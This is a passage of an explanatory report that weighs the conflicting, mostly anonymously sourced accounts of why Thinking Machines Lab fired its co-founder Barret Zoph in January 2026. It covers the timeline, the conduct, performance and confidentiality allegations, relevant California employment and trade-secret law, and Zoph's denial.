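# Conflicting accounts of Barret Zoph's January 2026 firing from Thinking Machines Lab

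## The people, the company and the events nobody disputes

On 14 January 2026, the artificial intelligence startup Thinking Machines Lab fired Barret Zoph, its co-founder and chief technology officer. About an hour after the company announced his departure, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had hired him and two of his colleagues. Both sides accept these facts. Zoph refers to "my termination", and an OpenAI executive told her staff that Mira Murati, the chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, had fired him that day. The two sides disagree about the reason, and most of the evidence on it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

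### The people

Most of those involved had worked together before, at OpenAI. Murati was chief technology officer there and played a leading role in developing products such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026). When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, she stood in for him, then supported his return and went back to her old job. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague's Startup* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Murati had supplied screenshots of internal messages to support the complaints against Altman. It speculates that OpenAI's hiring from her company is partly personal, but quotes nobody who confirms this.

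Zoph began at Google. According to a career summary in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, he joined the research group Google Brain in 2016 and OpenAI in August 2022. At OpenAI he became a vice president of research and managed the post-training team, which shapes how a model responds to people after it has learned from a mass of text. The summary mistakenly says that he left Google, rather than OpenAI, in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Zoph, Murati and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, all left OpenAI on the same Wednesday. Zoph's second spell at OpenAI began with the events of January 2026 and was short. In August 2026 Google announced that he would return there as a vice president of research and work on its Gemini models.

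Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had been a senior member of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Veeravalli (2026) in *Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile published by an investor's research arm. Sam Schoenholz, a researcher, had also come from OpenAI, but reports differ on whether to call him a founder. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, count Zoph and Metz as co-founders and put Schoenholz in the wider "founding team", while *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* lists all three as founders.

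Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of Applications, announced the hirings for the company. OpenAI had created the post for her, under Altman, who remained chief executive of the whole company. She had spent ten years at Facebook, where she rose to head the main app, and had then run the grocery delivery firm Instacart. Thurrott noted that she was already on OpenAI's board when Altman hired her. Later articles give her other titles, such as head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) deployment in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). By July, she had given up her full-time role, according to Hiru News' *Fidji Simo steps down from full-time role at OpenAI* (2026).

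Soumith Chintala, who already worked at Thinking Machines Lab, took over Zoph's job. In her announcement, Murati credited Chintala with more than a decade of important contributions to AI.

### The company in January 2026

Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her five co-founders, Zoph, Metz, John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Andrew Tulloch, all came from OpenAI. By Veeravalli's count, so did 20 of the first 30 or so researchers.

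In July 2025 the company said it had raised $2 billion from a group led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. It had no product or revenue at that point, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati's AI startup Thinking Machines raises $2 billion in a16z-led round*. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, gives the valuation as $12 billion and describes the deal as the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) ever. A month earlier, Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) had put the valuation at $10 billion "before the investment", which matches Hinchliffe's figure once the $2 billion is added.

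Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025, and it was still the company's only product in January 2026. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, or further training an existing AI model to do better at a particular kind of task. A researcher picks a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are open to download, and writes the training procedure. Tinker then runs the procedure across many machines and handles any breakdowns. To keep the cost down, it uses a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Veeravalli reports that a Stanford laboratory used Tinker to raise a model's accuracy in chemistry from 15% to 50%. But access was by waiting list, and Kahn and Goldman found no indication of when the company would offer a widely available model or start to earn revenue. The company released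 its first model, *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), in July 2026.

Meanwhile, the company was trying to raise more money at a much higher valuation. *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati* (Gairola, 2026) describes talks to raise more than $4 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. The company was also losing people. Meta had approached more than a dozen of its researchers in August 2025. All of them declined at first, but Tulloch accepted an offer in October. Once Zoph and Metz had also left, half of the six founders had gone in less than a year.

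Kahn and Goldman note that venture capitalists generally dislike seeing members of a founding team leave, so Thinking Machines Lab had a financial interest in how outsiders understood Zoph's exit. OpenAI was about to give him a senior post and had an interest in protecting his reputation. These interests could have influenced what people close to each side said about his exit, though neither makes an account false.

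### 12 to 15 January

No party has publicly challenged the following sequence. Veeravalli gives the clock times without a time zone.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 January | At Schoenholz's request, Murati sits down with him, Zoph and Metz | *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* |
| Wednesday 14 January | Murati fires Zoph and tells employees at an all-hands, a meeting of the whole staff | Gairola |
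| Wednesday 14 January, 4:13 PM | Murati posts on X that the company has "parted ways" with Zoph and that Chintala is the new chief technology officer | Veeravalli |
| Wednesday 14 January, 5:11 PM | Simo posts on X that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz are joining OpenAI | Veeravalli |
| Thursday 15 January | News reports say that at least two more researchers are leaving Thinking Machines Lab | Kahn and Goldman |

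The weekdays matter because the argument over motive depends partly on what Murati knew on the Monday and did on the Wednesday. The copy of her post that Gairola reproduces is dated Wednesday, 14 January 2026, so any retelling that puts the announcement on another day is wrong. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, also places the firing two days after the 12 January meeting.

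Some articles and posts are dated 15 January, probably because of time zones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026), for example, is stamped 1:32 AM UTC on the 15th, which was 5:32 PM on the 14th in California. Since it quotes both Murati and Simo, both posts must have been up by then.

Before Murati posted about Zoph's departure, the technology reporter Kylie Robison had reported on X that the company had dismissed him. Murati's post confirmed that he was leaving but did not confirm Robison's explanation or offer another. After one sentence about Zoph, Murati praised Chintala. Dataconomy observed that she mentioned no other staff changes, although Metz and Schoenholz were also leaving. Her phrase "parted ways" could describe either a dismissal or a resignation. Companies often use such wording when senior people leave, and its lack of detail is weak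 evidence for any version of events, because a company might keep quiet on legal advice whether or not it had a serious complaint.

Simo posted an hour later and said more about the hiring than about the exit. She wrote that the hiring had "been in the works for several weeks", that Zoph would report to her, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to him. Zoph shared her announcement and said he was "super excited" to join.

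### The competing explanations

The reasons that people have given for the firing come down to these:

- According to the conduct claim, which Robison reported from two unnamed sources, the company dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct"; Zoph says that it never gave him any such reason.
- According to the performance claim, he was not doing his job adequately, and here too Zoph says that the company never told him so.
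- According to the confidentiality claim, which Gairola relays from the magazine Wired, he shared confidential company information with competitors; Simo told OpenAI's staff that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.
- According to the retaliation account, which is Zoph's own, the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving".
- According to reports of a power struggle, the firing followed an attempt by Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz to win him more say over the company's decisions.

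Some of these accounts are compatible. A chief executive can be unhappy with a deputy's work for months and fire him only after hearing that he may join a rival.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines Lab told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than with anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Money may well be why people wanted to leave, but it does not explain why Murati fired Zoph before he could leave.

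### How to read "a person familiar with the matter"

Reporters use this phrase for someone whose identity they know but have agreed not to reveal. Bloomberg's June 2025 story about the company's funding gives a typical reason, that its sources "asked not to be identified because the information is private". The phrase could mean an executive who took part in the decision, an employee who heard the announcement, an investor who got a phone call that evening, or a friend of the man who lost his job. The reader usually cannot tell whether the source saw the event or only heard about it, or what the source stood to gain from a particular version.

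The Information reported that Murati told the all-hands meeting she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, and that Metz and Schoenholz resigned in the company's internal Slack chat during the meeting. All of this came from one "person familiar with the matter", so the account depends on that person's knowledge and honesty. The Decoder published the same account and credited The Information, so its article does not add a second source.

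Robison's report has two sources, which helps because one can catch a mistake or an invention by the other, provided that neither learned the story from the other. But her post does not make clear whether they had first-hand knowledge of Zoph's conduct or only knew what Murati had said about it. The post says that Murati announced the news at the all-hands. Two employees who attended that meeting could both truthfully report that she had accused Zoph of unethical conduct without knowing whether the accusation was fair.

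The number of sources can also change when one outlet repeats another's story. Gairola attributes Wired's report of the confidentiality claim to "a person familiar with Thinking Machines", while Gizmodo attributes it to "sources close to" the company. Someone who read only Gizmodo would think the allegation better supported than someone who read only Gairola. Being familiar with the company is also a looser qualification than being familiar with the matter, since it would fit almost anyone who works there.

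Zoph gave the Wall Street Journal a denial under his own name, and The Independent reprints it. He called any suggestion that the company had cited performance or unethical conduct to him "false and defamatory". His account is easier to test than an anonymous source's because readers know who is speaking and what he has at stake. They can also hold him to his exact words, which concern what the company told him when it dismissed him. He still may not be right, since he has an obvious reason to deny the charges whether or not they are true.

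Kahn and Goldman contacted Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab for their article, and each either did not respond or declined to comment on the record. People on either side may still have spoken to reporters anonymously.

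## The company's account: conduct and performance

Murati's public post gave no reason for the firing. Outsiders know the company's side only through anonymous sources who told reporters what she had said to employees, and through the Wall Street Journal's later investigation into the months before the firing.

Together, these reports make a coherent case against Zoph. In the summer of 2025, Murati reportedly learned that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague, which he at first denied. He took a break from work and came back with fewer responsibilities. Over the following months, she grew worried about how much he was getting done. In January, he and two colleagues asked her to give him more say in company decisions, and two days later she fired him. After all this, Murati could have lost confidence in both his honesty and his work, and might have wanted him gone whether or not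 OpenAI was interested in him. Zoph disputes parts of this and says the company never gave him either reason for firing him.

### Robison's post

Robison, who first reported the dismissal, is a writer and host at the technology publication Core Memory. Her staff page there, *Kylie Robison*, lists earlier jobs at Wired, The Verge, Fortune and Business Insider.

On a strict reading of her post, the phrase "unethical conduct" may be her two sources' own summary, and Murati may have announced the firing at the all-hands without giving that reason.

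Kahn and Goldman, citing Core Memory, give a stronger version, in which Murati, the chief executive, herself told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". In The Information's newsletter *Thinking Machines' Personnel Shake-Up*, Stephanie Palazzolo also writes that Murati used these words to staff, citing "a person with knowledge of the situation". However, Robison's post was already public by then and Palazzolo's source may have seen it, so the matching wording is weaker confirmation than it appears.

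The timing of Robison's post counts in the company's favour. She published it before Murati confirmed the departure, and so about an hour or more before OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph. Someone was already describing the firing as a matter of ethics, which makes it less likely that the company's side invented the charge in response to OpenAI's announcement. They could still have invented it earlier, since Murati had known from the Monday, according to OpenAI, that Zoph was thinking of leaving.

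The phrase is vague, and readers soon interpreted it in different ways. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler, in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, first took it to refer to the confidentiality claim. In an update dated 17 January, he wrote that "multiple reports" now tied the alleged misconduct to an office relationship that Zoph may have lied about when confronted. Siegler says he has no inside knowledge, and he discloses that GV, an investment firm where he was a partner for over a decade, has a stake in Thinking Machines Lab. His post is useful mainly as a record of how the story changed within three days. By then, nobody had published a statement from Murati saying which meaning she intended.

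She may have meant both. The reporter Alex Heath, summarising Wired's article in Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, writes of misconduct "including" the sharing of confidential information, which could mean there were other complaints.

### What Murati told the staff

Heath's sources described the all-hands as "tense", and he reports that at least a couple more employees resigned after it. Accounts differ on the reasons Murati gave her staff. *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, a news story by Erin Woo and Palazzolo in The Information, says she cited poor performance and contact with competitors. According to The Independent, the Journal reported that she told employees in an internal statement about problems with both Zoph's performance and his conduct.

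| Report | Reason that Murati reportedly gave staff | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Core Memory, as cited by Kahn and Goldman | "Unethical conduct" | Two unnamed sources in Robison's post |
| The Information, newsletter | "Unethical conduct" | One person with knowledge of the situation |
| The Information, news story | Poor performance and speaking with competitors | One person familiar with the matter |
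| Wall Street Journal, as reported by The Independent | Problems with performance and conduct | An internal statement to employees |

These could be different reasons, which would suggest that Murati changed her explanation or that some of the sources are wrong. They could also be accurate but partial reports of one explanation. For example, she might have told the meeting that she had fired Zoph for his performance and his conduct, and mentioned competitors as part of the conduct. An employee struck by the accusation of wrongdoing might repeat only "unethical conduct" to a reporter, while another might remember the complaint about his work and the remark about competitors.

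This second reading fits the reports better. The Journal's version includes both conduct and performance, and no other report contradicts it. No report describes Murati denying a reason that another report attributes to her. Palazzolo's name is on both of The Information's pieces, so one reporter was told of both "unethical conduct" and poor performance within a short time. It is unclear whether she heard this from one person or two.

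There are two reasons for caution. First, the Independent calls what the Journal described an "internal statement", which could be a written note separate from Murati's remarks at the all-hands, and the two may have differed. Second, "speaking with competitors" could mean either giving a rival secret information or asking a rival for a job. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* reports that Zoph had been talking to Altman since October about returning to OpenAI, which would fit the second meaning even if he leaked no secrets. Some chief executives would consider it unethical for a co-founder to do this secretly, though many employees would see it as looking for work.

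If all four reports are accurate, they show only that Murati accused Zoph of poor work and bad conduct on the day she fired him. Evidence of what he actually did has to come from the Journal's account of the preceding months.

### The relationship and the change of role

The Independent relays this order of events from the Journal:

- In the summer of 2025 Murati discovered that Zoph was dating a junior colleague who did not report to him.
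- Zoph at first denied the relationship, and later both he and the colleague confirmed it.
- He then took a break from work.
- In July he returned to a technical contributor role with fewer responsibilities.
- In the months before the firing, Murati expressed concerns about his productivity.

If Murati made the discovery in summer and Zoph was back by July, then the discovery, the denial, the confirmation and the break all happened within a few weeks. That is possible, particularly if the discovery came in early June and the break was short. But it means the company had dealt with the matter in some way about six months before it fired him. The Independent's headline says the company fired Zoph "after" the relationship emerged, which suggests the two events were close together.

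A relationship between two adults who work together is not misconduct in itself, and the most obvious objection doesn't apply here because neither person reported to the other. Their difference in rank could still matter, since a co-founder who is also chief technology officer of a small company can affect a junior employee's projects and prospects without managing them. Employers often ask senior staff to disclose such relationships for this reason. The Independent mentions no such rule at Thinking Machines Lab, so it is hard to say whether Zoph broke one.

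The reported denial may have mattered more to Murati than the relationship. If Zoph misled her when she raised the subject, she had reason to distrust him whether or not the company had a rule about dating. That would also explain why she might describe the problem as one of ethics, even though the colleague was not his subordinate. The Independent does not quote the conversation in which he reportedly denied the relationship. It also does not make clear whether he and the colleague later confirmed it to Murati, to someone else at the company or to the Journal.

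According to the Journal's anonymous sources, Zoph privately told Murati that the colleague had manipulated him into the relationship. The Independent quotes neither Zoph nor Murati on this. Even if he did say it, that would show only how he explained himself to his boss. The reporting also lacks the colleague's own account, so outsiders can't judge the accusation fairly. The remark doesn't support either side's explanation of the firing.

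Only Murati, Zoph, the colleague and perhaps a handful of others who dealt with the matter at the company would have had direct knowledge of these conversations. The Journal's sources were either among them or heard the story from someone who was. Much of the detail is embarrassing to Zoph, so some of it may have come from people sympathetic to Murati. But the account also includes facts that help him, such as the absence of a reporting line, which a version designed purely to damage him could have left out.

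Zoph's comments support part of the chronology. He told the Journal that he had worked as a contributor and defended the move as ordinary, so the change of role is not in serious doubt. The Independent prints no comment from him on the relationship or the reported denial. His silence on these points is weak evidence, since people have good reasons not to discuss their private lives with a newspaper. He denies that the company gave him misconduct as its reason for firing him.

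### Zoph's answers about his work

The performance claim is that Zoph came back in July to a smaller job and that Murati later thought he was not producing enough. Zoph gave the Journal an answer to each point.

He said of the smaller job that managers commonly return to work as individual contributors, meaning employees who do technical work without managing others. This is a fair point about the industry, where many senior researchers prefer building models to running teams and some move back and forth. The change of role therefore does not by itself show that the company had demoted him, but his answer does not explain why he made the move at that time. The Journal's sources place it straight after the relationship came to light and he took a break from work. The Independent does not report whether Murati imposed it, he asked for it or they agreed on it together.

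On productivity, Zoph said he spent two months as a contributor and took part in several projects. The company could presumably confirm or dispute this from its records of who worked on what, but readers cannot, because The Independent does not name the projects or describe his part in them. He could also have taken part in several projects and still done less on each than Murati expected.

He added that he took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. According to the Journal, Murati asked him in the 12 January meeting why he had not been doing his job "in recent months". If those months included his leave, the leave explains some of the missing work, and it would be harsh to hold that against him. If she had been dissatisfied since the early autumn, the leave accounts for only part of her complaint. The Independent does not give the dates or length of the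 leave.

The dates he does give leave his duties unclear for part of the autumn. If his two months as a contributor began when he returned in July, they ended in September, and his winter leave came later. In between, he might have gone back to managing people or had no settled role. This gap is probably the period that matters most to a complaint made in January about recent months. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* dates the start of his talks with Altman to October. That doesn't show he had lost interest in his job by then, because people can look for new work while doing their current work well.

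The gap also makes it difficult to say what "his job" was. Murati named Chintala chief technology officer only when Zoph left, which suggests that Zoph had kept the title until then. A chief technology officer would be expected to set technical direction and lead other people, while an individual contributor would be judged on his own research and code. Zoph could have been doing well as an individual contributor and badly as chief technology officer, in which case he and Murati could disagree about his performance without either of them lying.

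No outlet has reported a performance review or a missed deadline, and no named colleague has described Zoph's work. The Journal's sources say Murati had voiced concerns before January, which supports the company's account more than a complaint that surfaced only on the day of the firing would. But The Independent does not report whom she told, or whether she warned Zoph that his position was at risk.

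### Why January?

The delay is the hardest fact to reconcile with the company's account. Murati reportedly knew about the relationship, and about the denial, by July, but she kept Zoph at the company for another six months, apparently with his title. If his conduct was bad enough to justify firing him in January, it was presumably bad enough in the summer. In the week she fired him, however, he had just asked for more power and, according to OpenAI, told her that he might leave.

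One could reply that the relationship alone did not decide the matter. On this view, the company responded to the events of the summer by reducing Zoph's role and giving him a chance to recover, but his work then disappointed Murati and she ended the arrangement. This explains the delay quite well, since it takes months to conclude that a senior person is not performing. It also fits the question about his work that she reportedly asked him on 12 January. The earlier episode could also have made her less patient, since a chief executive might tolerate a slow autumn from a deputy she trusts but not from one she believes has lied to her.

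But this reply makes the conduct claim less convincing as an explanation of the firing. If performance was decisive, "unethical conduct" was at best an incomplete explanation, and it was the more damaging reason to emphasise. The company's defenders can say that both reasons were real and that people leaked the more dramatic one, which is plausible because so much of the reporting depends on what individual employees chose to repeat.

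The conduct might instead have been recent. Murati could have found out only in January that Zoph was talking to competitors and fired him promptly, in which case there was no delay to explain. Siegler's update describes reports that the summer's trouble over the relationship may have led Zoph to look for other jobs, and to talk to Meta before he returned to OpenAI. This version is close to Zoph's own, however, because it makes his plan to leave part of the reason for firing him. The two sides would then differ mainly over whether he did anything wrong while planning to leave.

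The company also had practical reasons to put off a confrontation. It announced that it had raised $2 billion in the same month that Zoph returned to work, and it lost another co-founder, Tulloch, in October. By then it was preparing to seek much more money. Firing the chief technology officer at any of these points would have alarmed investors. It would also have left the post vacant until November, when Chintala joined, according to Sources. He co-created PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, which made him a credible replacement. Nobody has reported that Murati recruited him as a possible replacement for Zoph.

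These considerations explain why she might have waited, but January was a bad time too. The company was still trying to raise money, and several of its investors told Palazzolo that the announcement took them completely by surprise. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Murati herself was surprised when Metz and Schoenholz resigned during the all-hands. Both details suggest that she decided quickly and prepared little for the consequences. She may have run out of patience in the Monday meeting after months of dissatisfaction, or she may have acted because she had just learned that Zoph might leave. A written complaint about his work from the autumn would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would show what she thought of him before he asked for more power or said he might go.

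## The allegation that Zoph shared confidential information

On the day of the firing, Wired reported that a source close to Thinking Machines Lab alleged that Zoph had shared confidential company information with competitors. Siegler reproduces the passage, including Wired's caveat that it could not verify the claim with Zoph, who had not immediately responded. Of the allegations against Zoph, this one is the most likely to involve illegal conduct if true, but the only public evidence for it is one anonymous person's account.

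No report identifies the information, which could be anything from computer code to a remark about the company's finances. The reports also don't name a competitor that received it, give a date, or describe evidence such as a message, a download log or an admission. It is unclear how the source knew.

Zoph does not appear to have publicly addressed the alleged disclosure. In The Independent, he denied that the company ever cited unethical conduct to him. That conflicts with any account in which the company confronted him about a leak when it fired him, but it does not settle whether he shared anything.

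No outlet appears to have independently confirmed the claim. The Information came closest by reporting a complaint about "speaking with competitors", which need not refer to a leak. The Journal's investigation, published some days later, covered Zoph's private life in detail. Yet according to The Independent's summary of it, Murati's statement to employees mentioned only his performance and conduct. "Conduct" could include a leak, but reporters who had confirmed that a chief technology officer passed secrets to rivals would probably have printed it, because it would be a major story.

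### How the claim changed in retelling

Other outlets soon repeated Wired's report, and several of them made the claim sound firmer or more specific than it was:

- Gairola's article, which Finviz carries, is fairly careful. It attributes the claim to one person, who told Wired that Zoph "was accused" of sharing information. But in the passage that Siegler quotes, the source makes the allegation, whereas here the source seems to be passing on somebody else's.
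- Gizmodo, which turned the one source into several, at least keeps the word "allegedly".
- The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* correctly separates Robison's report from Wired's. It then adds that OpenAI "would be the obvious candidate" to have received the information. This is The Decoder's own inference from where Zoph went next.
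- Siegler's first reading of "unethical conduct" as a leak was openly speculative, but a hurried reader could come away thinking that Robison had reported one.
- Heath's newsletter, Sources, goes furthest. It has Wired reporting that Zoph "committed misconduct that led to his firing", including the sharing of confidential information. The word "alleged" has gone, and the leak has become a cause of the dismissal.

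If Zoph did share confidential information with a rival, OpenAI was not the only possible recipient, which weakens The Decoder's inference. Wired's source referred to competitors in the plural, and according to Siegler's account of later reports, Zoph had also talked to Meta.

Gizmodo and The Decoder also go straight from the alleged leak to OpenAI's statement that it did not share Murati's concerns. This order suggests that Murati had accused Zoph of leaking and that OpenAI was responding. She may have accused him in private, but neither outlet quotes her doing so. Heath, who saw the Simo memo, describes the concerns more broadly, as about a firing for "unethical reasons".

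Some later coverage omitted the allegation. Dataconomy repeated only one point from Wired, that the parting had not been amicable. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* attributed Zoph's exit to "alleged misconduct" without mentioning a leak. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, published in August, does not mention the allegation at all. Editors may have doubted the claim or lacked room for it in short articles about other subjects.

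### What California law allows

An employee who meets a competitor might discuss a job, describe their own work in general terms, or reveal information that the employer has a right to protect. California law treats these very differently, but coverage of Zoph's firing often doesn't distinguish between them.

The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 16600* (2024) voids a contract to the extent that it stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. An amendment that took effect in January 2024 requires courts to read the rule broadly, so that it voids any non-compete clause in an employment contract, "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless one of a few exceptions applies. Thinking Machines Lab therefore could not ordinarily have held Zoph to a promise not to work for OpenAI after he left.

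Zoph had more obligations while he was still employed. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod*, a 2020 California appeal case, employees who had promised not to compete with their employer while they worked there argued that section 16600 made the promise void. The court disagreed, according to Justia's summary, *Techno Lite, Inc. v. Emcod, LLC*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Employers May Prohibit California Employees From Competing During Employment* (2020) that the section does not affect an employee's duties during employment. Another law firm, AALRR, notes that employees may generally prepare to compete if they do so on their own time and with their own resources.

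Company officers owe a particularly strong duty of loyalty, and the Supreme Court of California's *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen* (1966) roughly shows its limits. Judson Glen was president of Bancroft-Whitney, a law book publisher in San Francisco. In 1961 he secretly negotiated with a rival publisher to run its new western division, and he signed a contract four weeks before he resigned. Bancroft-Whitney did not seriously argue that this was improper. Glen's employment was at will, so either side could end it at any time, and he had no duty to give notice before negotiating.

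Glen lost the case because he also helped the rival hire his colleagues. He offered jobs to two managing editors and the treasurer while he was still their president. He then asked the personnel department for the editors' salaries and copied them onto 56 index cards, one for each editor. At a hotel in Carmel, he and the two managing editors went through the cards, deciding whom to invite and how much to offer. LexPlug's *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen*, a brief of the case, counts disclosing the salaries and misleading his superior about the threat of a raid on the staff among his main breaches. The trial court had cleared everyone, but the Supreme Court held that Glen had violated his duties and that the rival, which had cooperated and benefited, was liable for unfair competition.

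By this standard, Zoph could discuss a job at OpenAI while he was chief technology officer without breaching his duty, even if he kept the talks from Murati. A lawyer for the company would care more about whether he had recruited Metz and Schoenholz, who went to OpenAI with him. Their leaving together does not show that he did, since all three had worked at OpenAI before and it could have approached each of them directly. Bancroft-Whitney, however, was a California corporation. Many startups incorporate in Delaware, and if Thinking Machines Lab did so, Delaware law would probably govern Zoph's duties as an officer.

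California Civil Code *§ 3426.1* defines a trade secret as information that has actual or potential economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. An employee who has a duty to keep such information secret and discloses it without consent has misappropriated it.

An employee can share confidential information without taking any documents. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has a model jury instruction for criminal trade-secret cases under which facts an employee has memorised can qualify as trade secrets. The instruction treats skills and talents developed at work separately. This distinction matters in AI research because much of a researcher's value lies in judging which experiments are worth running.

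"Confidential" is also a broader term than "trade secret". Employment contracts often require staff to keep internal matters confidential even if they don't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and section 3426.7 of the California Civil Code leaves employers free to sue for breach of contract whether or not a trade secret was involved. Wired's source might therefore have meant anything from a stolen training method to an indiscreet comment about morale.

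### A hypothetical job conversation

This example is hypothetical and does not describe anything Zoph is known to have said. The chief technology officer of a California speech-recognition software startup meets an executive from a larger rival for coffee.

She begins the conversation about a job by saying that she is unhappy and would consider leaving to run a research team. Her chief executive might be angry to hear of it, but her wish to leave is her own business. Siegler speculates that a company could stretch "confidential company information" to cover an employee's willingness to leave, but such willingness seems unlikely to meet the definition of a trade secret.

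The executive asks what she works on. She replies that she has been improving the software's accuracy in noisy rooms and that she is good at spotting faults in training data. She has shared nothing confidential so far, because her company already advertises the work on accuracy, and spotting faults is her own ability.

He then asks how the startup cut its error rate so quickly. She explains that her team added a particular kind of artificial echo to the recordings, in proportions that took months to work out. She has given nothing away if the company has published the method. But if only six people know it and the company restricts access to the files, she has probably disclosed a trade secret, even though the conversation is still friendly and she is speaking from memory. Mentioning an approach that failed could also disclose a trade secret, because the rival can then avoid spending months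 on it.

Finally, she mentions the startup has enough cash for seven months. Whether this is a trade secret is debatable, but she may well have broken the confidentiality clause in her contract.

The executive's company could also be liable if he knew that she owed a duty of secrecy and pressed her for the method, because the statute's definition of "improper means" includes persuading someone to breach such a duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets*, Apple similarly alleges in a July 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI recruited candidates from Apple and "extracted their knowledge" of Apple's confidential information.

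A colleague who saw the two of them in the café could truthfully report that the chief technology officer had spoken with a competitor. But to tell whether she had disclosed anything confidential, the colleague would need to know what she said about the echo and the cash, and whether her company had kept those facts secret. The public has no such information about Zoph's conversations.

### Has anyone gone to court?

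A web search covering the period up to December 2026 found no lawsuits over Zoph's departure, only disputes involving other companies. The search did not separately cover demand letters or retractions, so it doesn't show whether there were any. Companies also usually keep demand letters private.

Those other disputes show how much detail an employer gives when it sues. Apple's complaint is 41 pages long and names two former employees as defendants, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued one of its first engineers, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok system to bring to OpenAI. xAI claims that he admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A detailed complaint can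 still fail, and a federal judge dismissed a trade-secrets case that xAI brought against OpenAI itself, according to a Dataconomy headline. But defendants in such cases at least know what they are accused of, and outsiders can compare the claims with the evidence.

Thinking Machines Lab apparently did not sue, which counts slightly against the confidentiality claim. If it had proof that its chief technology officer had given valuable secrets to a much larger rival, it would have had good reason to ask a court to stop the rival from using them. But it might have held back because a suit would have prolonged an embarrassing story while it was trying to raise money, and could have required it to describe its secrets to a competitor's lawyers. It might also have thought the leak too minor to pursue, or settled the matter privately.

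Zoph does not appear to have sued either, although he called it defamatory to suggest that the company had cited unethical conduct to him. This counts little against him, because to sue over the leak allegation he might first have to find out who Wired's source was, and the other side's lawyers could then ask to see his messages with OpenAI.

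## Zoph's and OpenAI's account: fired because he was leaving

In the week after the firing, Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that the company had fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" and had never told him that his work or ethics were the reason. OpenAI had given its staff a similar account on the day of the firing, in a memo from Fidji Simo. If this account is right, Zoph was already leaving when Murati fired him, and her complaints about him were not the deciding reason.

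### What Zoph's statement rules out

The Independent reprints a denial from Zoph that covers only what the company told him. He says the company did not "cite to me" any performance reasons or unethical conduct "as the reason for my termination". That statement would still be true if Murati had accused him of unethical conduct in front of the whole staff.

Zoph's quoted words are about his termination, so they don't cover complaints Murati made while he still worked there. On 12 January, before firing him, she reportedly asked him why he had not been doing his job, which was a complaint about his performance. The Independent blurs this distinction by paraphrasing Zoph as saying that the company never cited performance issues to him. That paraphrase would contradict the Journal's account of the meeting, but his quoted words do not.

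Zoph also applies "false and defamatory" only to "any suggestion otherwise", meaning any suggestion that the company did give him those reasons.

| If this were true | Would it make Zoph's statement false? |
|---|---|
| The company told him it was firing him for poor work or unethical conduct | Yes |
| Murati gave those reasons to staff but not to him | No |
| Murati criticised his work before she fired him | No |
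| His work really was poor, or he had misled her | No |
| She decided to fire him before she knew he might leave, but did it afterwards | No, though he implies the opposite |

It would be unfair to treat the gaps as admissions. Zoph can't know what Murati privately thought, so a careful person or lawyer would stick to what the company told him. He also defended his work separately by describing his projects and his leave.

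A dismissal letter that named a reason would be enough to disprove his statement if it is false, and the company would have a copy. Nobody has published one, and The Independent, which asked the company for comment, prints no reply. This counts only a little in his favour, since employers seldom release personnel papers to win an argument in the press.

If both his statement and the reports from the all-hands are accurate, Murati gave her staff a reason that she had not given him. Fear of a lawsuit could explain why she did not tell him, but it would also have been a reason not to tell the staff. She may have thought he already knew. Or she may have needed a reason to give the staff, one she had not relied on when she decided to fire him, which would fit Zoph's account better.

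### The Simo memo

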